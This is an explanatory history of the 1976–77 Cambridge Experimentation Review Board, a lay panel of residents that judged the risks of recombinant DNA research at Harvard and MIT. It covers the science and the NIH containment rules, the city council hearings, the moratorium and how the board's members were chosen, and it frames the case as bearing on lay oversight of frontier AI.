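# The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board: A Lay Panel's Judgment of Recombinant DNA Risk, 1976–77

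## Recombinant DNA and its feared hazards in 1976

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board was a panel of residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who studied from August 1976 to January 1977 whether genetic experiments planned at Harvard and MIT would endanger public health. It was a lay panel, meaning a group of non-specialists who judge a technical matter, and none of its members was a research biologist. The board recommended that the work go ahead under added conditions, most of which the city made law in February 1977. Its record is relevant to the current question of whether lay panels could competently judge the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

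The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources and copying the result inside a living cell.

### How researchers cut, joined and copied a gene

DNA is a ladder-shaped molecule whose rungs are pairs of chemical bases, written A, T, G and C. A pairs with T, and G with C. A gene is a stretch of the ladder whose sequence of bases holds the instructions for one protein. Before the 1970s biologists had no good way to isolate a single stretch of an animal's DNA and get enough of it to study. The method that changed this went roughly as follows, with toad DNA as the example:

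1. The researcher breaks open toad cells and extracts their DNA.
2. A restriction enzyme, a protein that bacteria make to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, cuts the toad DNA wherever a certain sequence occurs. The enzyme EcoRI cuts at GAATTC. It cuts the two strands four bases apart, so each fragment ends in a short single-stranded tail reading AATT.
3. The same enzyme opens a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome. The plasmid's tails match the toad fragment's tails, so the two stick together when mixed, and another enzyme, ligase, seals the joints. Most fragments of DNA cannot copy themselves. The plasmid can, and it copies the toad fragment along with itself.
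4. The researcher mixes the new rings with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), after a calcium salt has made the cells permeable. About one cell in a million takes up a ring.
5. The plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. A dose of that antibiotic kills the cells without a plasmid, and each survivor multiplies into a colony of identical cells, called a clone.

A virus that infects bacteria can also serve as the carrier, or "vector", in place of a plasmid. A host-vector system consists of the bacterium that receives foreign DNA and the small DNA molecule that carries it in. In 1973, Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used EcoRI to combine two plasmids, each with resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Within about a year, researchers had also put DNA from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium.

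### Why a gut bacterium caused alarm

Researchers chose *E. coli* because they knew it better than any other bacterium. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) made the worry about using it public in their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They pointed out that strains of *E. coli* commonly live in the human intestine and can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects.

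The usual reply was that laboratories used only K-12, a strain taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s that had since weakened in culture. Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at the US National Cancer Institute, explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that K-12 does not normally settle in the bowel but survives passage through it, and could pass a plasmid to the bacteria living there. Researchers could choose plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Even those can move if the cell first picks up a second plasmid that can transfer itself, though such transfers were usually too rare to detect in tests that imitated natural conditions.

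### The feared routes to harm

For any of the feared harms to occur, a bacterium had to receive a dangerous gene and express it. The bacterium then had to leave the laboratory and either survive outside or pass the gene to a hardier microbe.

The dispute over recombinant DNA began with tumour viruses. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group was also interested in putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells and that *E. coli* grows in the gut. Berg put off the *E. coli* step. Some evidence about the virus itself was reassuring. Millions of people had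 accidentally received it in contaminated early polio vaccine, and Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, reported no sign that it had harmed them. But nobody had data on the effects of carrying the virus's genes in gut bacteria, which is different from exposure to the whole virus.

The worry about antibiotic resistance had more evidence behind it. Bacteria of different species already pass resistance genes to one another on plasmids. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, attributed the rapid spread of resistance over the previous twenty years to this natural exchange. It was still conjecture that a laboratory would create a combination not found in nature, and that it would escape and reach a disease-causing species.

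Another fear concerned genes that nobody had identified. In a "shotgun" experiment, the researcher cuts up an organism's entire DNA and clones the fragments without knowing what most of them do. A fragment might carry the gene for a toxin or a hormone. Berg and colleagues added that the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in certain tumour viruses. This fear was the most speculative, since in 1976 it was unclear whether a bacterium could use an animal gene at all. The best evidence NIH could cite was a piece of yeast DNA that apparently let *E. coli* make a nutrient it had previously needed from outside. The main practical hope for the technique, producing medically useful substances in bacteria, depended on the same unproven step, so anyone who thought the benefits likely had some reason to take this hazard seriously too.

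Competition among bacteria was a reason to doubt all three fears. Foreign genes are generally a burden, and bacteria that carry a burden are outcompeted. NIH calculated that a new organism that made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, which takes less than nine days at one generation an hour. The argument holds for most inserted genes, but it fails when the gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does in a patient taking that antibiotic.

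NIH acknowledged in its impact statement that every route to harm was speculative, because no one had ever made a hazardous agent with recombinant DNA. There was little more evidence that the safeguards would work. NIH said confidence in them "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience with the experiments.

### From the Berg letter to the NIH guidelines

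In the 1974 letter, usually called the Berg letter, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee urged caution, but not a halt, in cloning animal DNA. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. The signatories said that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would prevent some worthwhile research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the pause.

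The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had picked for their expertise, along with sixteen journalists and a few lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume with safety barriers matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should wait.

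NIH then turned this into detailed rules. Its advisory committee argued over three versions, and most of the critics who wrote in about the mid-1975 draft thought it too lax. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, also took the proposal to a broader group that included consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. When NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, it described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976).

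The guidelines put off some experiments entirely: cloning DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, making recombinants with genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Singer conceded that the strictest containment might well have held the dangerous recombinants, but the guidelines still ruled out making them because the consequences could be so bad if containment failed.

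### The containment levels

For all other experiments, the guidelines required two kinds of barrier, so that one could still work if the other failed. Physical containment, graded P1 to P4, used laboratory construction and practices to keep organisms inside. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3, depended on how poorly the host bacterium and its DNA carrier survived outside the laboratory.

| Level | Main requirements |
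|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard microbiological practice. The public may enter, and researchers may still draw up liquids by mouth through a plugged pipette. |
| P2 | Similar construction, with a steam steriliser in the building. Limited access during experiments, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets or similar equipment for work that throws a lot of fine droplets into the air. |
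| P3 | Separation from public areas by airlocks, controlled corridors or other double doors. Air flows inward, and all open-vessel work takes place in safety cabinets. Staff wear gloves and laboratory clothing that stays inside. |
| P4 | A separate building or a completely isolated zone, with sealed walls, airlocks and treatment of waste and exhaust air. Work takes place in sealed cabinets, and staff change clothes on entry and shower on leaving. |
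| EK1 | Standard K-12 with plasmids or bacterial viruses that spread poorly. |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened system. Laboratory tests must show that a genetic marker on the vector survives outside special laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than one in 100 million. |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. |

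Singer gave the Californian legislators the limit of one in 100 million. To meet it, researchers could develop bacteria that need unusual nutrients or die on contact with bile, or plasmids that stop working at body temperature. NIH had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system before anyone could use it. By January 1977 it had approved a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted one for EK3.

Each type of experiment was given a P level and an EK level, on the general assumption that DNA from closer relatives of humans is more dangerous. Shotgun experiments with most plant DNA needed only P2 and EK1. Those with DNA from birds, or from mammals other than primates, needed P3 and EK2. Those with primate DNA needed either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2, and because no EK3 system existed, most of them needed a P4 laboratory in practice. Experiments with DNA from primate embryonic tissue needed only P3 and EK2.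 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Researchers who used purified DNA, free of harmful genes, could generally lower either the P or the EK level by one.

These assignments were less exact than they look. Singer said that many were based on informed judgment because data were lacking. The guidelines deliberately set the initial levels high, and NIH was to review the guidelines at least once a year as evidence came in.

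### Who had to obey

The scientist in charge of an experiment was responsible for safety day to day, which meant assessing the danger, training the staff and reporting accidents. Each institution had to set up an institutional biohazards committee to review the safety of its experiments, and NIH reviewers checked the proposed precautions when they considered a grant application.

The NIH guidelines governed the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH only expected everyone else to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) confirmed that the original version bound only research with NIH support. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but the guidelines still gave NIH no way to stop a company spending its own money from doing even the prohibited experiments.

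### Questions of hazard and questions of acceptability

Arguments about recombinant DNA were often about two different questions. One was the factual question of hazard, meaning what harm could occur and how likely it was. The other was whether the risk was acceptable, a value judgment about whether it should be run, by whom and under what conditions.

Singer thought it very unlikely, but not impossible, that inserted DNA might turn K-12 into a germ that causes disease, and said that the safeguards were there to prevent an "unlikely, uncertain, yet unacceptable event". How unlikely it was is a hazard question, and experiments on K-12 could narrow the range of answers. Even if they had shown the chance to be tiny, someone would still have had to decide whether people living near a laboratory should bear it for the sake of new knowledge and possible medicines, and whether those people should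 have a say. Expertise in bacterial genetics does not settle that, and a neighbour who accepted every one of Singer's estimates could still reasonably have objected. The NIH committee that drafted the guidelines had dealt with both kinds of question. In July 1976 it had fourteen members, of whom thirteen held scientific or medical posts and one was a professor of public affairs.

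## The City Council hearings of June and July 1976

### Harvard's plan and the dispute among its biologists

Harvard wanted to convert two rooms of its Biological Laboratories, an old building in a residential part of Cambridge, into a P3 laboratory. Researchers there would put DNA from warm-blooded animals into *E. coli* to study how higher organisms control their genes. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber (2025) attributes the plan to Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, and reports that NIH provided $500,000 for it.

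The public had one early chance to comment, in February 1976, when Harvard put a notice in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle* for a meeting about plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. Scheffler writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that the notice listed "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and that few people came.

Harvard's biologists were already arguing about the plan. Ruth Hubbard, a professor of biology, and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate in the same department, opposed it. Their colleague Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if Harvard built the laboratory. Two university committees nevertheless cleared it. A group of Harvard scientists chaired by the biologist Daniel Branton agreed that the building could safely house the facility, and the Committee on Research Policy approved the experiments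 on 4 June.

Its chairman, Francis Pipkin, told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that there was "no evidence from which to decide" and no reason to think the work "ultra-dangerous". Hubbard told the same reporter that the work "hasn't been proven not to be a health hazard". Both thought evidence was lacking, but they disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Walter Gilbert, who planned to use the laboratory, was much more confident. He compared the chance of creating a virulent germ to that of a meteorite devastating Cambridge the next day, and said researchers would know whether a strain was dangerous before it could leave the building. That second claim is hard to reconcile with shotgun experiments, which used DNA fragments that researchers had not identified.

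### How the plan became a city matter

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, had been arguing for a year that the public should take part in decisions about recombinant DNA research. Its Boston chapter had made this case in a letter to the Asilomar participants. In the spring of 1976 its MIT members surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat. The group also warned that exhaust from Harvard's proposed laboratory would blow towards a daycare centre.

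Harvard's dissenters invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the Committee on Research Policy discuss the plan. Then, on 8 June, the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". It reported that no Harvard official could guarantee safety and that several expected some microbes to escape. Branton tried to calm fears about Cambridge by saying that people came to Harvard from everywhere, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". The city manager saw no need for the city to act, because nobody had raised a health issue.

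One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the article. Vellucci, who came from a working-class Italian-American family, had fought Harvard for years over its tax privileges and expansion, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Leber thinks Vellucci probably took up the laboratory to raise his popularity, and he did court the press. Scheffler gives more weight to local experience. Vellucci's voters in industrial East Cambridge had long resented that decisions about where to put workplaces ignored their health, and Vellucci suspected that his own father had died of a disease contracted at work. He could easily have had both motives.

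After talking with Hubbard and Wald, Vellucci drafted an order for a public hearing, and the council approved it. His assistant told The Harvard Crimson that it was up to the university to show "that the dangers aren't real". In his press announcement, Vellucci promised to keep an open mind but said he was currently against the project.

### The demand for zero risk

The first hearing opened at seven in the evening on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, and ran until about midnight. High school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" to a packed chamber, and protesters held up a banner reading "No recombination without representation".

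Much of the surviving testimony comes from video that Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, recorded with students. Weiner found the city's official transcript "filled with inaccuracies". His team cut the tapes into a half-hour film, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), and Leber points out that Weiner wanted to show science is not neutral. The film is therefore better evidence of what the councillors asked than of how well the scientists answered over the whole evening.

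Vellucci began by telling the speakers to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand scientific abbreviations. He then read out a long list of questions, including "Is there zero risk of danger?" No scientist could have said yes, even about a hospital laboratory or a bakery, so the question was useless as a test of hazard. But asking it did establish in public that some risk remained, which left the council to ask whether residents should accept it.

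Ptashne replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. This was true but weak evidence of safety, because the technique was only about three years old and scientists had voluntarily held off on the experiments that worried them most. Clem, a councillor, asked what "the hell" Ptashne would do if he did produce one. Ptashne answered that the probability was "extraordinarily low", less than the risk people take every day in crossing the street, and Clem told him he hadn't answered the question.

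Clem's objection was fair, because he had asked about an emergency plan and Ptashne had given him a probability. The comparison with crossing the street also had two weaknesses that a layperson could spot. Cities count traffic deaths, but nobody had the data to calculate the chance of a recombinant epidemic. People also mostly choose to cross the street, while a laboratory's neighbours would have had no choice about its bacteria. Cambridge Day, looking back after fifty years, reports that lay listeners reacted badly to the language of probability. Their distrust came partly from Vietnam, Watergate and recent scandals over experiments on people, though the lack of data also justified it.

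Clem also thought it contradictory that Ptashne wanted to do the research because scientists knew so little about the genes of higher organisms, yet claimed to know enough to rule out danger. This objection was weaker, because a scientist can be ignorant of how animal genes work and still know that K-12 does poorly outside the laboratory. It is strongest for DNA fragments with unknown functions, since one of them might help the bacterium survive.

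Vellucci's best question was whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. It could be answered without knowing the absolute risk, because better containment and fewer neighbours both reduce exposure. The remaining dispute was whether the reduction justified the cost and delay. Vellucci also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in nearby Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean said he would be sympathetic to Vellucci's position.

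### Evidence about infections and escape

Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT and a member of Science for the People, told the council about his own workplace, where researchers handled disease-causing bacteria such as *Salmonella*. "In our labs, people get sick," he said. In *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a Distillations podcast episode that includes recordings of the hearings, King recalled also telling the council that his laboratory poured *Salmonella* down the drain without decontaminating it.

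This was useful evidence that microbes reached laboratory workers and the sewers, two steps in the feared chain of events. It did not show whether K-12 carrying foreign DNA would make anyone ill, because *Salmonella* already causes disease and K-12 does not. It also did not show that infections spread from workers to the public. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, claimed in a debate with Wald that autumn that research organisms had infected nobody without a laboratory connection in fifty years. If he was right, King's evidence was mainly about a danger to staff, which was still a public health matter in Cambridge because many of them lived there.

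Hubbard argued that containment could not hold *E. coli* because workers would carry it out on their clothes and skin and in their throats. This argument is stronger against physical containment than against biological containment, which relies on escaped bacteria dying. But biological containment was largely untested, and Hubbard told The Harvard Crimson that nobody knew how *E. coli* becomes pathogenic when it does.

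The councillors had no way to settle this. One of them, Saundra Graham, asked what benefits the research would bring and why it had "been dropped in our laps", since "we are not scientists". King replied that the choice of pipette was a scientific issue, but whether to go ahead was a matter of social policy, because the public paid the taxes and bore the risk. He was right about who should decide, but the council still needed some estimate of the hazard to decide well.

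### Clem's examination of the process

Clem later said he had realised early on that he was "not technically capable or able to evaluate the element of scientific risk", so he had looked at how the guidelines came about and who wrote them.

At the hearing Clem tried this approach on Maxine Singer, who had come to present the guidelines on NIH's behalf. Singer had helped organise Asilomar and was one of its more cautious participants. She was surprised that people thought her unconcerned. "I have been concerned, and I continue to be concerned," she said, and called the guidelines a very responsible answer to that concern. Clem asked her whether she believed in civilian control of the military. She said the question was unexpected and off topic. Clem thought it was the fundamental issue, because people with a vested interest in an activity should not be in charge of both promoting and regulating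 it.

King made the same charge more bluntly: "Those guidelines are like having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety." He said the people behind them were doing the experiments themselves and did not represent the public health community, the unions or the wider public.

The record largely supports the charge of a conflict of interest. NIH both funded and regulated the research, and scientists dominated its advisory committee. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, add that most of the panel already used recombinant DNA techniques or planned to, and that some of its advisers had commercial interests. But other facts count in the process's favour, including the NIH director's consultations outside science, rules stricter than Asilomar's, and Singer's own caution. A fair examination has to include these facts,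 and the surviving exchanges do not show Clem asking about them.

Someone who knows no biology can use Clem's method to find out who had a stake in the rules, which groups weren't represented, and whether anyone independent would check compliance. They can also find gaps in coverage. For example, they can see that privately funded companies were free to ignore the guidelines, even though their bacteria would be no safer than a university's.

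The scientists' conflict of interest was a good reason to give their assurances less weight and to seek an independent review, but it could not show whether the experiments were dangerous. A committee with a conflict of interest may still write good rules, or even rules that are too strict, and an independent committee may know no more about the hazard than anyone else. King's tobacco comparison is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that tobacco is harmful, but nobody had comparable evidence about recombinant DNA.

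Supporters of the research replied that the people who knew most about the bacteria favoured going ahead. In *The Inevitability of Discovery*, published in The Harvard Crimson that July, Jim Cramer answered that generals know most about waging war and still need civilians to restrain them. He also named two distinguished scientists who dissented. The comparison works for the decision to go to war, but less well for a question like the range of a missile, where a sensible civilian would still ask the generals and then have someone else check the answer.

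Vellucci told the television programme *Nova* that since Nobel laureates disagreed with one another, it was up to him as a layman to decide, and he would have to side with the dissenters. This rule treats disagreement among experts as a reason for caution, regardless of how many are on each side or what they argue. Applied consistently, it would stop almost any new line of research that had one eminent critic.

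### The second hearing

Vellucci proposed that the city insist on a halt to all recombinant DNA experiments for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment by members of his department and by about half of the biology department, including work that nobody had called dangerous. Vellucci replied by recalling that he had found millions of dead fish in the Charles River as a boy, and complained that Harvard put chemicals into the sewers. This was a fair reason to ask what Harvard put down its drains, but it did not address Ptashne's objection that the ban was too broad.

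Between the hearings, several prominent scientists tried to prevent the ban. In a letter of 2 July, Berg (1976) told the mayor and council that the risks were "largely conjectural" and the guidelines stricter than the scientific evidence required. He had led the call for a pause in 1974, so he was hard to dismiss as reckless. But he also warned of "self-appointed vigilante groups" and a "conspiracy of repression", which was unlikely to win over a council that resented being left out. More usefully, he suggested that the city join the scientists in monitoring compliance with the guidelines. He overstated one safeguard by saying that the specially weakened organisms could not survive in nature, when the EK2 standard allowed a small rate of survival.

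The council met again on 7 July, before another overflowing crowd. According to Gizmodo, Hubbard told the meeting that she was "frankly terrified at the idea of playing evolution". Cramer thought that neither side had served the council well. Several cancer researchers spoke, and Vellucci complained that they made a longer moratorium look like a vote against cancer research. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, called this a misrepresentation, because the work was years away from any use against cancer. He asked why, if there was no urgent need, they should not take the time to lower the risk. On the other side, Wald spent most of his time on the environmental causes of cancer, which had little to do with the laboratory.

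Some testimony was more useful. Richard Lewontin, a Harvard biologist, warned that an ambitious researcher might do P4 work in a P3 room. An airlock would not prevent that behaviour. William Petri, a research fellow, suggested moving the experiments to a less crowded place rather than stopping them.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the hearings

Harvard had handled the disagreement internally, but the hearings brought it before the people who would live with the result. Scientists had to explain themselves in ordinary language and admit that the risk was not zero. Hubbard later told Weiner that the councillors had made a "fairly genuine effort" to understand something new to them, and that it did not worry her if some could not pronounce "recombinant DNA". A specialist should have been ready for several of the councillors' questions, especially those about emergencies and location.

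The format was a poor way to find out how large the hazard was. The councillors can hardly have studied the guidelines before they questioned Singer, since NIH released them the same day. When speakers contradicted one another on whether *E. coli* could be contained, the hearing simply moved on to the next speaker. Nobody could question two experts side by side, ask for the data behind each claim and return to the dispute a week later.

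Science for the People, which wanted a much wider ban, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both hearings, including the opponents. Even so, the critics were plainly heard.

Vellucci had warned that the experiments might produce a Frankenstein's monster. In 1977 he admitted that he "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because the press was never satisfied without it. Because the council was asking about public health, speakers at the hearings mostly did not discuss the ethics of genetic engineering, which Cramer thought needed a national debate.

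### The moratorium, July 1976 to February 1977

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, much shorter and narrower than Vellucci's proposal. It also voted to set up the review board, and the city manager named its members in August. Clem told GBH News in 2026 that handing the matter to a committee "neutralized" the grandstanding by slowing things down.

Accounts differ on what the moratorium covered. Scheffler describes it as applying to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People wrote that autumn that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, and objected to that limit. The narrower version is more credible because the group was complaining about research it could see continuing at Harvard and MIT. Its objection had some logic, since if NIH had misjudged an experiment as low-risk, the public would have had almost no physical barrier to protect it. By drawing the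 line at P3, the council relied on the only risk rankings available, which came from the same committee whose independence Clem had questioned.

The moratorium was a "good faith" request. Time reported that the universities were not legally bound to comply, although Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent threats to public health and the council could have tried a stronger measure.

When the three months ran out, the council unanimously added three more, partly because it wanted to see NIH's environmental impact statement. Daniel Hayes, who by then chaired the review board, said the board and the university scientists had agreed on the extension before the vote (Strike, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). Meselson said he did not object to giving the board reasonable time.

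The extended moratorium was due to end on 7 January 1977, two days after the board delivered its report. Vellucci said this left too little time to evaluate the findings and asked for another 90 days. The council refused but agreed to 30. Dalton explained in *DNA, Eventually* that the extension affected only MIT, which had some P3 laboratories ready. Harvard did not expect to finish its own until May or June.

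The three periods add up to about seven months, and The Economist's *One city's concern* gave the same total in February 1977. Accounts of a six-month moratorium, including Leber's and Park and Thacher's, appear to count only the first two periods. The delay ended on 7 February, when the council voted to let the research continue under a city ordinance.

Harvard would have spent most of the delay building the laboratory anyway, though Gizmodo reports that the controversy led Tom Maniatis, a young professor, to move his research group to Cold Spring Harbor. Harvard never used the new rooms for P3 experiments. According to Leber, NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time the rooms were finished, and Ptashne could do his work in an ordinary laboratory.

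## How the review board was chosen and how it learned

### Sullivan's case for a panel of residents

The council left the design of the review board to the city manager, James Sullivan. On 6 August 1976 he sent the councillors a four-page letter that named nine residents, set out their task and explained why he had rejected two other kinds of panel.

Some people had urged Sullivan to combine supporters of the research, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (Sullivan, 1976), and at a press conference he compared such a panel to a "debating society" (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). Others wanted biologists and geneticists because the experiments were so complex. Sullivan answered that the city had the problem only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so it would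 be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views". He also mentioned the trouble that could come from letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest, which was close to Clem's complaint about the NIH guidelines.

His argument against a mixed panel was sound as far as voting went. The board still spent months listening to advocates, but they had no vote. His argument against including scientists works best for molecular biologists, many of whom wanted to use the technique. It is weaker for, say, an epidemiologist from another city, who could have known a lot about infection without a stake in recombinant DNA. Sullivan did not discuss that option in the letter, though one of the residents he chose was a specialist in infectious disease.

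### Whether the residents were unbiased

Sullivan wrote that a committee of residents could approach the subject "in an unbiased manner" and make sure that public safety always came first. These aims are in some tension, because a panel that always puts safety first has already decided how to weigh it against new knowledge and possible medicines.

The members' careers did not depend on the experiments, which was an advantage over a panel of molecular biologists. But they still had a stake, because they lived near the laboratories and would have been among the first to suffer from an accident. They had probably also formed opinions by August, after two crowded hearings and weeks of press coverage. Sullivan's letter mentions no attempt to find out what they already thought.

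There were specific reasons for doubt about two of the board's members. Scheffler describes Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University, as aligned with Science for the People, which had campaigned for wider restrictions. Sullivan had told the board to send its advice to the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, who was also the board's chairman and so would have voted on advice to himself.

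Some members' later statements also suggest they differed in outlook. In December 1977 three of them advised the city committee that succeeded the board. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, held Harvard and MIT officials responsible for making sure researchers followed the guidelines. Krimsky stressed that people living near biological laboratories had a right to know what went on in them. In 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open in Cambridge, Mary Nicoloro told a hearing that "every mother in East Cambridge is very frightened". She wanted such facilities built in isolated areas (*City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans*, The Harvard Crimson, 1980). These remarks are weak evidence of what anyone believed in August 1976, because they came after the study, which may have changed the members' minds.

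Park and Thacher thought commitment was one of the board's strengths. They agreed with Sullivan that the members were independent of the universities, but they gave part of the credit to members who understood political power and worked for "the people's interests". Sullivan trusted residents for nearly the opposite reason. "Independent" probably describes the board more accurately than "unbiased". Park and Thacher also warned that other cities could not count on the same result, because it depended on the attitude of the official who chose the members.

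### The members and how lay they were

Sullivan said he had contacted people from different walks of life and different parts of the city. His letter described the nine as follows.

| Member | Sullivan's description |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale | Physician; Commissioner of Health and Hospitals; chairman |
| Daniel Hayes | Businessman; former mayor and city councillor; vice-chairman |
| John Brusch | Physician, board-certified in infectious diseases |
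| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to the board of directors of Sancta Maria Hospital |
| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer; partner in his own firm |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor; former chair of the Health and Hospitals Committee |
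| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee; director of a family and children's charity |

Later accounts fill in some of the members' jobs. Cambridge Day reports that the nun on the board worked as a nurse and that another member was a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. Park and Thacher list a saleswoman and a homemaker. These were probably Nicoloro and Wheeler, since Sullivan listed only their civic roles.

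At the press conference Sullivan called all nine members "laymen", which was true only in the sense that none of them had done biological research. They couldn't judge from experience whether a plasmid would move from K-12 to a hardier bacterium. But five of the nine had worked in health care or overseen it, and Brusch's specialty was directly relevant to one step in the feared chain of events, from swallowing a microbe to falling ill. LeMessurier designed structures that must not fail, although the load on a beam is much easier to calculate than the survival of a bacterium. Krimsky studied technical policy professionally, and Leber describes him as a philosopher of science.

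The board was also far from a random sample of the city. Sullivan said he had picked citizens "who have participated in Cambridge life", and two of them had sat on the council that would receive the board's findings. The board's experience is therefore better evidence about a hand-picked group of civic-minded residents with some medical knowledge than about nine people drawn by lot.

### Why sources count seven, eight or nine members

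Sullivan appointed nine people. Comunale then gave up his vote because of the possible conflict of interest, as Park and Thacher explain, and Hayes took over as chairman. That left eight voting members, and Dalton called the board an "eight-person committee" when it presented its findings in January 1977.

Park and Thacher's description mixes the board's original total of nine members with its later total of eight. They list nine occupations, including two physicians, but also write that the board had equal numbers of men and women. Sullivan appointed five men and four women, so the numbers were equal only after Comunale stepped aside.

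Cambridge Day, in an article published fifty years later, puts the number of members at seven. This is probably a mistake, because Dalton still counted eight after the study had finished.

### What Sullivan asked the board to decide

The board had to consider whether recombinant DNA research at the P3 level in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". Sullivan listed six tasks:

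- to review the NIH director's decision to release the guidelines;
- to review the methods of physical and biological containment that NIH recommended, without being limited to them;
- to review how anyone would monitor compliance with the safety procedures;
- to review how anyone would monitor compliance with the rules on physical containment;
- to review procedures for accidents, such as a fire in a laboratory;
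- to advise the health commissioner on what it found.

Most of these tasks suited a lay panel. Its members could find out who inspected a laboratory or what would happen in a fire without estimating the chance of an epidemic. Clem had failed to get an emergency plan from Ptashne in June, and Sullivan's list put emergency planning on the agenda.

The main question was harder to answer as written, because no honest panel could have ruled out "any" adverse effect, just as no scientist could have promised Vellucci zero risk. After Sullivan's announcement, Vellucci still said he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" before he would vote for the research, and he compared the danger to the mysterious disease that had recently struck attendees of an American Legion convention in Philadelphia.

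The board settled on a less absolute standard. According to Scheffler, proponents had to show that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". In a criminal trial this standard protects the accused by making the prosecution prove guilt, but the board used it to make the researchers prove safety. This settled the earlier disagreement between Pipkin and Hubbard about the burden of proof, in Hubbard's favour. Unlike Vellucci's standard, it allowed some risk to remain, though it set no numerical limit. Members had to decide for themselves which doubts were reasonable, and that depended partly on how bad the possible harm was and who would bear it, so the standard combined the hazard question with the acceptability question.

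In his letter, Sullivan had asked the board only about the hazard. Yet Cramer reported that the board would recommend whether the city should permit the research, which required judging whether the risk was acceptable. Sullivan had not asked members to weigh the benefits, or to compare Harvard's building with a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area, as Vellucci had suggested in June, but he left some room for such questions by describing the listed reviews as "among other studies".

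### The board's powers

With Sullivan's approval, the board could hire scientific consultants and clerical staff and call on city employees. It could ask for reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT and for the plans of P3 laboratories. It could also seek advice from local, state and federal officials and take questions from residents.

The board could ask for witnesses and documents, but Sullivan gave it no way to compel them, and the letter set no budget. The universities still had a strong reason to cooperate, since the council was unlikely to lift the moratorium until the board had reported. Daniel Branton, who headed Harvard's biohazards committee, told Cramer that a citizens' committee was a proper way to reach a decision.

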